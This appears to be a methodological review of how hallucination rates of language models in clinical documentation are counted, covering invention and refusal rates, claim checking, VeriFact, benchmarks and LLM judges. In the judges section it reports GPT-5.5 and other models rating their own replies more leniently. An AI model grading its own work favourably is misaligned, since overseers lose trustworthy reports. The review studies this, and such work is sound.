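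Clinicians already mark uncertainty in this way. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 62,811 note sections at the University of California. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging to reworded passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all the hedging from the passages they reworded. Their most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly". The drafts apparently often sounded more certain than the clinicians were. However, the study counted ordinary words such as "or" and "if" as hedging, and a hedge doesn't show whether the doctor or the software made the inference.

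A direct test would give clinicians the same answers with and without labels and count how many unsupported claims they acted on. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiment, in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), used models as the readers. A model added to each of 300 hospital admission records a diagnosis that the record did not contain, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Other models then summarised the hospital stays.

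The main model's summaries repeated the added diagnosis 24.6% of the time when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16.1% of the time when it rarely does. The summaries nearly always kept the hedge, and they presented the possible diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of the comparisons. Standard quality scores did not detect the additions.

The additions could still cause harm despite the hedge. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that the record did not support the added diagnosis in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. A label that also named the findings behind each inference might help a reader dismiss an unsupported diagnosis, but the experiment tested only the hedge.

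## Counting unsupported answers against the record

The argument over grounding depends partly on how often models give unsupported answers, and researchers calculate that rate in different ways. Some divide the number of unsupported answers by the number of all questions, or of only those the case text can't answer. Others count separate claims instead of answers. The same set of answers can look nearly perfect by one measure and poor by another.

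### Three rates

If someone labels each question as answerable or unanswerable from the case text before the model sees it, three rates cover most of what a user needs to know.

> Invention rate = unanswerable questions that got an invented answer ÷ all unanswerable questions
>
> Wrongful refusal rate = answerable questions that the model declined ÷ all answerable questions
>
> Claim support = claims that the case text states or implies ÷ all claims in the answers

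The first two rates should be read together, because a model that declines every question never invents anything but has a wrongful refusal rate of 100%. Claim support detects errors that both rates miss, such as an invented effusion in an otherwise correct answer about the X-ray.

A model can inflate its claim support by repeating the case text. If it answers the allergy question with only an invented "no known drug allergies", its claim support is zero. Adding 19 accurate statements about the pneumonia raises it to 95%, but the reader gets the same false assurance about allergies.

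Many studies instead publish the share of all answers that contain something unsupported. That figure depends heavily on the mix of questions:

overall rate = u × i + (1 − u) × a

Here u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, i is the invention rate, and a is the share of answerable questions whose answers contain an unsupported claim. In a hypothetical example, i is 40% and a is 2%.

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Overall rate of unsupported answers |
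|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 21.0% |

The model behaves identically in all three rows, but a researcher who asks mostly about facts in the text will report a rate five times lower than one who asks about missing facts half the time.

### Recounting the neurology study

The 98.1% that Gao and colleagues reported for the neurology study includes the 26 answers with added content. Of the other 184 answers, 156 came directly from the screenplay (the condensed case) and 28 were refusals.

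The screenplay did not contain the answer to any of the 28 questions the model declined, including the four that the researchers counted as errors. If the 26 answers with added content also concerned facts missing from the screenplay, then 54 questions were unanswerable, and the model invented an answer to 26 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for teaching | 206 ÷ 210 | 98.1% |
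| Faithful to the screenplay, including refusals | (156 + 28) ÷ 210 | 87.6% |
| Answers with added content | 26 ÷ 210 | 12.4% |
| Invention rate | 26 ÷ 54 | 48.1% |
| Wrongful refusal rate, judged by the screenplay | 0 ÷ 156 | 0% |

The 48% rate holds only if all 26 answers concerned absent facts. Some may have combined a stated fact with an invented detail, such as a symptom from the screenplay with a made-up duration. If half of the 26 did, the invention rate would be 13 out of 41, or 32%.

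The relevant figure for a teacher who wants a believable case is 98.1%, but the invention rate matters more for a clinician asking about a real patient, and even 32% would be far too high. It is also not clearly better than GPT-3.5's 56% in Holderried and colleagues' study, where the prompt had no fallback wording. That figure includes questions whose answers a reader could infer from the script, so the rate on unanswerable questions was probably higher.

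The perioperative study doesn't allow the same calculation, because Trewren and colleagues don't report how many questions the model rightly declined.

### What a count of zero allows

The upper limit of about 0.5% for Trewren and colleagues' zero in 547 answers comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is r and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a zero count 5% of the time satisfies

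(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the hallucination rate for 547 answers is 0.55%. At that rate, a hospital tool would produce about 55 hallucinations in every 10,000 answers.

The real limit is higher, because the answers came from only five cases, with about 109 answers each. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per case and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same case. With a correlation of 0.01, the 547 answers are equivalent to about 262 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 3.5%.

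The limit also leaves out the plausible additions, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model went beyond the text.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Grading whole answers hides how much of each one is wrong. Claim-level checking is more precise, and it can be done by a person or a program in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself.
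2. Look for the passage of the case text that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Count the labels.

Suppose a model summarises the pneumonia case as follows: "He had right lower lobe pneumonia, received ceftriaxone and azithromycin for five days, went home on day 6 and has no known drug allergies."

| Claim | Passage in the case text | Label |
|---|---|---|
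| He had right lower lobe pneumonia | Fever, cough, consolidation and two antibiotics | Supported, by inference |
| He received ceftriaxone | "He receives ceftriaxone and azithromycin" | Supported |
| He received azithromycin | The same sentence | Supported |
| The antibiotics lasted five days | None | Not addressed |
| He went home on day 6 | "goes home on day 4" | Contradicted |
| He has no known drug allergies | None | Not addressed |

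Claim support is three out of six, or 50%, but the result depends on how the grader splits the sentence, even though the answer contains the same three errors each time. A grader who treats "received ceftriaxone and azithromycin for five days" as a single claim has to mark all of it unsupported, leaving one supported claim out of four, or 25%. Another grader might separate "he had pneumonia" from "it was in the right lower lobe", and "he went home" from "it was on day 6", which gives five supported claims out of eight, or 63%.

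### How much models differ in splitting text

Researchers usually have a language model split the text into single facts, and the number of facts varies widely between models. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 0.98, and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. The models differed less on nursing notes, which are shorter.

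The researchers also measured the quality of the lists in two ways:

> Fact precision = listed facts that follow from the note ÷ all listed facts
>
> Fact recall = sentences of the note that follow from the list ÷ all sentences in the note

Precision was usually higher than recall. On discharge summaries, GPT-4o's precision was 97.0% and its recall was 79.0%. Clinical experts reviewed a sample of the fact lists by hand and found that only one in 20 captured everything in its note. Even some lists of more than 200 facts were incomplete.

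Missing facts matter because a checker can't grade a claim that the splitter has dropped. If the splitter overlooks the erroneous claim "no known drug allergies" in the answer about the pneumonia patient, the answer scores higher than it should. The problem is probably smaller for answers of one or two sentences than for the long notes in this study, and all four models are now old. Even so, a difference in claim support between two studies may come from the splitter rather than the models that wrote the answers.

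Splitting can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary in which several tests, including a heart ultrasound, together showed no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eyes. The splitter turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eyes, which makes no medical sense.

### VeriFact and agreement between clinicians

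VeriFact is a program that automatically checks each statement in a text against a patient's full record. It splits the text into statements and the record into facts, retrieves the facts most relevant to each statement, and has a language model choose a label for the statement. The best versions retrieved 50 facts per statement. A short case text doesn't need this retrieval step, because the checker can read the whole text for each statement.

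The labels differ slightly from those in the pneumonia example. "Not supported" covers partial support as well as contradiction, and "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter. One summary stated that a patient had been put on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this as not supported because the retrieved notes gave a procedure as the reason. The summary's explanation was plausible enough that a reader could easily have accepted it.

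To test the program, Chung and colleagues split accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements. Each patient had one account written by a clinician and one written by a model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the standard, and further physicians settled the 478 statements on which the first three disagreed.

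| | VeriFact's best agreement with the standard | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims from model-written text | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences from model-written text | 92.7% | 84.7% |

The researchers suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, comparing its 92.7% with the clinicians' highest figure, 88.5%. VeriFact's figure rose to 93.2% in the later journal version, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). But the 92.7% is for sentences, while the 88.5% is for single claims. The comparison also favours VeriFact because it is scored against a majority label, which contains fewer slips than the individual labels clinicians are scored against. If there were only two labels and each clinician independently chose the right one 94% of the time, two clinicians would agree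 with each other only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). VeriFact may therefore be about as good as a typical clinician, but the figures don't show that it is better.

The clinicians agreed far less about the claims that matter most here, those that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". Agreement on these was between 31% and 34%. When two of three people choose one label and the third chooses another, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. "Not supported" was therefore often one clinician's opinion against two others. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not addressed", agreement ranged from 31% to 51%.

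A single clinician's count of unsupported claims is much less reliable than one would expect from the overall agreement of 88.5%. Merging the two negative labels improved VeriFact's agreement with the standard on human-written text by 10 to 15 percentage points, but the merged count no longer distinguishes a wrong discharge date from an invented allergy history.

### Test sets built on patient records

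Several public test sets contain questions about patient records, but most can't be used to calculate an invention rate. *EHRNoteQA* (2024) tests models on the kinds of questions clinicians ask about discharge summaries. Its scores for 27 models correlated well (0.78) with clinicians' grading of answers to a separate set of questions, so it is a useful guide to which models answer well. But a score for correct answers doesn't measure what a model does when the summary doesn't contain the answer.

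A newer question set, *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), follows each question about a patient with a second one about where the answer came from. It has 8,036 pairs, all multiple-choice. Some of the wrong options are plausible for the patient but appear nowhere in the notes, so a model that relies on what is typical can choose them. The models were worse at identifying the source than at answering the question. Every question has one correct option, so the set contains no unanswerable questions.

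ArchEHR-QA, the set behind the competition for answering patients' questions, gives two scores. Soni and Demner-Fushman had people mark each sentence of the note excerpts as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question. A system must write a short answer and cite the sentences it used. Its factuality score combines the precision (P) and recall (R) of those citations, counting only essential sentences as correct:

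factuality = 2PR/(P + R)

The relevance score is the average of six measures of how similar a model's answer is to one written by a clinician. When the researchers tested three open models, the best factuality score was 51.8% and the best relevance score was 33.8%.

The factuality score measures whether a model cites the right sentences, not whether its answer is true to the note. If a model answers the X-ray question with "right lower lobe consolidation with a small pleural effusion" and cites the correct sentence, it scores 100%, even though the note doesn't support that answer. A low score doesn't prove that the model invented something, because it may have written an accurate answer and cited the wrong sentences. People also disagree about which sentences are essential. When clinicians reviewed the 3,450 original labels, they changed 797.

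ArchEHR-QA has few, if any, unanswerable questions. The researchers paired each patient's question with a note only if they judged that the note could help answer it, and they adjusted details of the question to fit the note.

The *Medical Hallucination Benchmark* (MHB; Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using questions that sound relevant to a published case report but can't be answered from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reports and wrote the questions, some of which were about tests that did not appear in the report. It also wrote criteria for grading the replies, and physicians reviewed the criteria. Another part of the test set uses conversations between patients and an assistant.

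Its hallucination rate is the number of failed criteria divided by the total. On the case reports, the rate ranged from 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.4% for Qwen3-235B. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 34.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 53.3%. These models are no longer current, but calculating the rate this way would cause problems with newer ones too.

In one example, a man has blood in his urine and cancer of the oesophagus, and the question asks for his "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist. Two of the three criteria require the model to reject the index and not to invent values for it. The third requires it to discuss kidney function. A model that rejects the index and invents nothing, but leaves out kidney function, fails one of the three criteria and gets a hallucination rate of 33%.

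Averaging over criteria also hides how errors are distributed. If every question has four criteria, a model that fails all four on a quarter of the questions has the same 25% rate as one that fails a single criterion on every question. The prompt asked models to answer "according to current guidelines and evidence", which encourages them to go beyond the report. Because the case-report questions are all meant to be unanswerable, this part of the test can't show whether models wrongly refuse to answer.

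### Why shared words are a poor guide

Some automatic scores, of which ROUGE and BLEU are the best known, compare an answer with a reference answer by counting shared words. They take little computation, but they work poorly for clinical facts because a single word can reverse the meaning. If the reference answer is "He went home on day 4", the wrong answer "He died on day 4" still shares four of its five words with the reference.

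| Answer | Reference words it contains | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| He went home on day 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) | No |
| Discharged on the fourth day | 2 of 6 (33%) | Yes |

In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in real documents. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on genetic findings. At a hospital in Essen, eight open models rewrote the board's technical reports in plain German for patients. One prompt contained only instructions, and the other added an expert-written example for each section.

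Adding the examples improved most of the automatic scores, which included word overlap with expert-written versions. Seven oncologists marked the errors in 50 documents from the best-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B. They found at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, in 5 of the 25 documents generated without the examples and 10 of the 25 generated with them. Adding the examples also changed the most common type of error from language errors to factual ones.

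The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that examples cause harm, but it does show that higher overlap scores don't guarantee safer documents. The examples may have taught the model to write like the expert, which raises the scores, without helping it get this patient's facts right.

A more basic problem with reference texts is that the record itself may not support them. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had models write discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions from the earlier clinical notes. They then split these summaries and the physicians' own into facts and checked each fact against the notes. The notes supported only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries. The physicians presumably drew on conversations, later decisions and their own reasoning, none of which the models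 had.

A model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss more than 80% of the reference. To score higher, it would have to guess, and the word-overlap scores rewarded guessing. For the general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts and only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones.

The true share of supported facts was probably higher than 18.8%, because the check was strict. It did not allow clinical inference, and when the notes were split into pieces, a single piece had to support the whole fact. A conclusion that combined a test result in one piece with a prescription in another would have counted as unsupported.

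### When the reference is wrong

VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so it will mark a claim as supported even if the claim repeats an old misdiagnosis from that record. It also can't detect omissions, because it checks only what the answer contains.

Facts lost when a record is condensed also change the count. In the neurology study, the wrongful refusal rate is zero when checked against the screenplay, but at least 4 of 160 when checked against the published reports, if those reports contained none of the 26 additions.

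Databases filled in by people contain errors as well. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, had Llama 3.1 8B extract up to 61 items per patient from German notes on 100 people with prostate cancer. Study nurses and physicians had already entered these items in a research database. A medical physicist checked the entries for the last ten patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction. A perfect model scored against the original entries would have appeared to make errors at about that rate.

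The researchers also looked at a field that the staff had often left blank, the date of a score for how well the patient coped with daily activities. In 24 cases, the model supplied a date where the database had none. The notes contained the information in 23 of these cases, although a simple comparison with the database would count all 24 as inventions. According to the paper's list of these cases, the model's date matched the notes in only 14.

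Nachbar and colleagues sorted every comparison by whether the model and the database each had a value, so readers can calculate rates that an overall score doesn't show. The model matched the corrected database on 83.8% of items for the ten checked patients.

| Model | Database | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | Value | 79.0% |
| Different value | Value | 8.6% |
| No value | Value | 2.0% |
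| Value | No value | 5.5% |
| No value | No value | 4.8% |

The model supplied a value for 5.5 of every 10.3 items that had none in the database, or about 53%, although its prompt gave it a default for missing information. It wrongly left out only about 2% of the items that did have a value. The 53% is an estimate from ten patients and a small model, and some of the added values may have been in the notes but missed by the physicist. The 83.8% figure alone does not show how often the model filled in missing values.

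### A minimum protocol for a fair count

A study of unsupported answers needs at least the following steps to produce rates that others can compare.

1. Save the exact case text that the model receives, and use it as the main standard. If the text is a shortened version of a longer record, compare the two and report the missing facts separately.
2. Before running the model, have two people label each question as answerable, unanswerable or based on a false premise. Report how many there are of each, and set aside any question on which the two can't agree.
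3. Decide in advance which inferences count as supported. Label them separately from direct statements, so that a stricter reader can recalculate the result.
4. Split every system's answers into claims by the same method. Have a person check a sample for dropped, merged or distorted claims, and publish the number of claims per answer.
5. Have at least two clinicians who didn't write the cases label the claims without knowing which system produced them. Report their agreement on contradicted and unaddressed claims separately, since high agreement on easy claims can hide disagreement on these.
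6. Go back to the source for a random sample of the claims that passed as well as for those that failed. Rechecking only the failures can only improve the model's score.
7. Publish the invention rate, the wrongful refusal rate and claim support as counts with their denominators, along with any important omissions. Repeat each question several times, and calculate the uncertainty by case, because answers about the same patient tend to share errors.

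The number of unanswerable questions limits what such a study can establish. By the rule of three, a study would need 300 independent unanswerable questions, with no invented answers, to show that a model's invention rate is probably below 1%. If the model invented answers to 30 of the 300, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. The neurology study had at most 54 such questions, spread over three cases.

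## Whether a language model can do the checking

The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's test statements needed about two and a half minutes for each label, and few research groups could label thousands of answers at that rate. Many studies therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. Critics object that the choice of judge can change the result. A judge may also share the weaknesses of the models it grades, and those models often failed to spot gaps in discharge summaries.

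In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five LLM judges differed widely in how often they flagged hallucinations in replies from two small models acting as dental hygiene coaches. They flagged between 3.5% and 39% of replies, depending on the judge and the coach. Without expert labels, the researchers couldn't tell whether the strictest judge was finding real errors or raising false alarms.

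### Four judges and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters when a question lacks information. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of health conversations with grading criteria, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then replied: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, instead of answering confidently. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

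| Model that replied | Judged appropriate by GPT-5.5 | By Claude Opus 4.8 | By Grok 4.3 | By Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

Any two judges agreed on 88% of the replies on average. That sounds high, but the judges approved about 78% of all replies, so two judges who approved replies at random at that rate would agree 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, adjusts for this:

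(0.88 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.65

Researchers usually call 0.65 substantial agreement, yet GPT-5.5's score still varied by 22 percentage points between judges.

When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which put it second among the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies as overconfident, close to the 33% for Gemini, which ranked last. Part of the difference is because GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently. After adjusting for leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 gained 11 points from judging itself. Gemini also gained 11 points, Grok gained 4, and Claude lost 2.

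The overall same-provider effect had a p-value of 0.04. There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the true pairing gave the largest effect, so the p-value was 1/24, the smallest this test could produce. With only one model per company, the test can't show whether judges favour their own company's models or just their own style of writing.

Other evidence on whether models favor their own answers is mixed. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared nine judges on answers to medical flashcards. Four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did, and the fifth rated them 4 points lower. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports no systematic self-preference among three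 leading judges on four clinical tasks. A study can easily avoid the problem by not letting a model be the sole judge of its own answers. In Afrasyab's panel of four, removing any one judge did not change the ranking.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written each one or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician approved 52%, the other clinician 70% and Afrasyab 54%. On the same replies, the judges approved between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5). All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of the replies, a kappa of 0.47, so how lenient the judges appear depends heavily on which clinician they are compared with.

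Adding judges did little to solve this. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges had approved. Requiring a unanimous vote matched that clinician's decisions about as well as Grok alone did. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions, a panel of three judges agreed with physicians no better than a single judge did.

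### Deletions that left the question answerable

The 50 labelled replies came from 33 shortened conversations. Afrasyab audited these and found that 14 were still answerable after the deletion, and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks that should not have been judged on whether the reply expressed uncertainty. In one conversation from the wider test, a woman six weeks after giving birth asked for a three-month plan for mild postnatal depression. She had good support and no thoughts of harm. The judge marked GPT-5.5's plan as overconfident, though she had arguably given enough information for a first plan.

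The judges' approval rate was 21 percentage points above that of the human majority for all 50 replies, and 29 points above it for the 28 replies to clinical questions that really did lack information, so these flawed deletions don't explain the judges' leniency.

The form of the deletion seems to matter more. In 24 of the 33 conversations, the message stopped in the middle of a word. The judges' approval rate was 27 points above the human majority's for replies to these messages, but only 4 points above it for the 12 replies to messages that ended naturally. A case text that doesn't mention allergies still reads as complete, so those 12 replies are the closest match, but they are too few to show whether judges would be lenient with replies about such a text.

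Afrasyab also removed information from 100 multiple-choice questions in MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. Software could grade the answers by matching the chosen letter, so no judge was needed. With nothing removed, the models answered 92% to 96% correctly. When Afrasyab deleted the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct", the models chose a wrong option 6% (Gemini) to 18% (Claude) of the time. When Afrasyab removed the patient's description and added an option saying there was not enough information, the range was 10% (Grok) to 20% (Claude). The prompt had warned the models that such an option might be right, so the rates could be higher without that hint. Claude had been the most cautious model in conversation but had the highest error rate in both tests, although the differences between the leading models were within the margin of error.

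Replacing the correct option in 200 MedMCQA questions with a true substitute led the models to choose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time. In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment, where the substitute was usually false, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 80.8% of the time. The difference suggests that the substitute's wording caused many of the errors in that experiment, though the models and prompts also differed. Removing the context from MedMCQA questions produced error rates of 86% to 92%, but Afrasyab discounts these rates because the questions are short and usually answerable without the context.

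### Omissions leave nothing to look up

A judge can check an invented effusion by searching the case text for one. But if an answer about the pneumonia patient's treatment mentions ceftriaxone and leaves out azithromycin, nothing in the answer is false, so the judge has no phrase to look up. To detect the omission, it must first work out what the answer should have contained.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on this problem using notes of medical consultations. They first considered using clinicians' own notes as the standard, but all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcript. They built their test in four steps instead:

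1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three other model checks audited the list.
2. The researchers repaired the note so that it contained the listed facts.
3. They made copies with a single error. In 298 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one.
4. A panel of models confirmed each removal. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

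The next test measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the result was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. The two designs that combined this instruction with a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes. Repeated votes and automatic prompt rewriting didn't produce a usable detector at the same computing budget either.

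Turning the search for omissions into a series of lookups helped. One detector uses several model calls to list the facts in the transcript, grade their importance and check the note for each one. It flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The other uses a single prompt that tells a model to list and check the facts, and lets it reason before it answers.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
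| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both detectors still miss most omissions. When the removed fact was restated elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the rate of wrongful flags rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt, so a hospital would have to reset the thresholds on its own notes.

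For questions about a case text, these results support using a judge to find unsupported additions, because the judge can search the text for each added claim. A wrongful refusal should also be easier to catch than an omission, since the question specifies the fact to look for. But the 79% to 94% is an upper limit for practical use, because it depends on comparison with a correct version of the same note, which a clinician checking a new answer doesn't have.

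### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

Some studies give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A rubric for the X-ray question might require the answer to mention right lower lobe consolidation. An answer that mentioned it but also invented an effusion would still get full marks, because the rubric's writers would not have anticipated that error.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting single errors of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence, into answers to medical questions. Each answer was scored with and without its error. On HealthBench and two similar collections, the two versions most often received the same score. HealthBench's rubrics did best, but they ranked the original above the altered answer only 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half.

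Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics were particularly poor at detecting wrong doses and numerical thresholds, even though the reviewers strongly agreed that these errors could change a patient's care.

Criteria that named specific medical facts worked better than general ones. In a separate test with very detailed rubrics, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of tied scores on the hardest cases from 3.6% to 39%. Farrow and colleagues also tried adding each error type to the rubric as a criterion. The judge then caught 90.6% of invented evidence, but it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones.

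A model split 380 answers, each altered to include an error, into claims and searched for evidence on each claim, a search that isn't needed when checking claims against a case text. It picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the answers and marked 87.5% of those errors as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those flags were correct.

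### False alarms in the Scout deployment

Judges can also be too strict. Scout is a tool at Duke Health in North Carolina that searches a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check Scout's outputs for 70 tasks using a modified version of VeriFact. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies.

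The researchers then checked by hand every claim in the outputs for five patients.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Supported by the chart on manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 |

Most of the claims the judge flagged as errors were therefore sound. Sometimes the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. At other times it marked a reasonable summary as inaccurate or counted the omission of irrelevant material as an error. Of the six claims the reviewers counted as unsupported, two were factually correct but lacked a proper citation.

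These five outputs weren't typical of the 70, because they contained 17 of the judge's 51 flags. The judge caught all six unsupported claims, but a judge that catches only 61% of such claims would still catch all six about 5% of the time. Scout also searches long records, whereas a short case text would give the judge fewer chances to overlook evidence.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a similar problem with consultation notes. After review, only 57% of the judge's hallucination flags were correct. Most of the false flags marked legitimate clinical summarising, such as paraphrases of the patient's account. So a judge's false alarms can come from the same disagreement over inference that divides the people who set grading standards.

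### Why most flags can be false

When unsupported claims are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that the judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It would then flag 18 unsupported claims and 49 sound ones.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 20 | 18 | 2 |
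| Sound | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. A study that used the judge's count would report an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same judge would correctly flag 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 sound claims, so 82% of its flags would be correct. A judge can therefore look reliable on a test set with many planted errors and still produce mostly false alarms in a clinic. In the five Scout outputs, the judge wrongly flagged 11 of 181 sound claims, or 6%, close to the 5% in this example.

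The judge could still save a lot of work. A person who reviewed only the 67 flagged claims would find 18 of the 20 unsupported ones. At two and a half minutes per claim, the review would take less than three hours, compared with about 42 hours for all 1,000.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can recover the true share of unsupported claims. Let r be that share, s the judge's catch rate and f the rate at which it wrongly flags sound claims. The judge then flags

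flagged share = s × r + f × (1 − r)

of all claims, and solving for r gives

r = (flagged share − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. It estimates s and f from a sample that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error.

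When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on f.

| Assumed rate of wrongful flags | Corrected share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.8% |

A mistake of one percentage point in f, the rate at which sound claims are wrongly flagged, can change the estimated error rate by half or more. Lowering the catch rate from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 2.0% to 2.3%. To measure a 5% rate of wrongful flags to within one point, researchers would need about 1,800 independent sound claims with human labels, and the Scout check had 181.

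The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one correction for several models assumes the judge treats them all alike. GPT-5.5 grades its own replies leniently, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Since Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, the formula can't fix any mistakes in them.

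### What human checking can settle

People can reliably judge whether a passage supports a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and an LLM judge classified 70 claims, each paired with a supporting quotation, as fully, partly or not supported. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for each pair of raters. Agreement is lower when the rater has to find the problem without help. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a judge and a physician looked for invented details about the patient in 500 answers to case vignettes, and their kappa was 0.61.

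Clinicians often disagree with one another too. *CARE* (2026) reports that two clinicians marking hallucinated sentences in medical summaries had a kappa of 0.79 on one dataset and 0.42 on another. In Farrow and colleagues' review, paired reviewers agreed only 69.2% of the time on whether an error would change care. Excluding four types of error that often don't alter the treatment itself, such as overconfidence, raised agreement to 84%.

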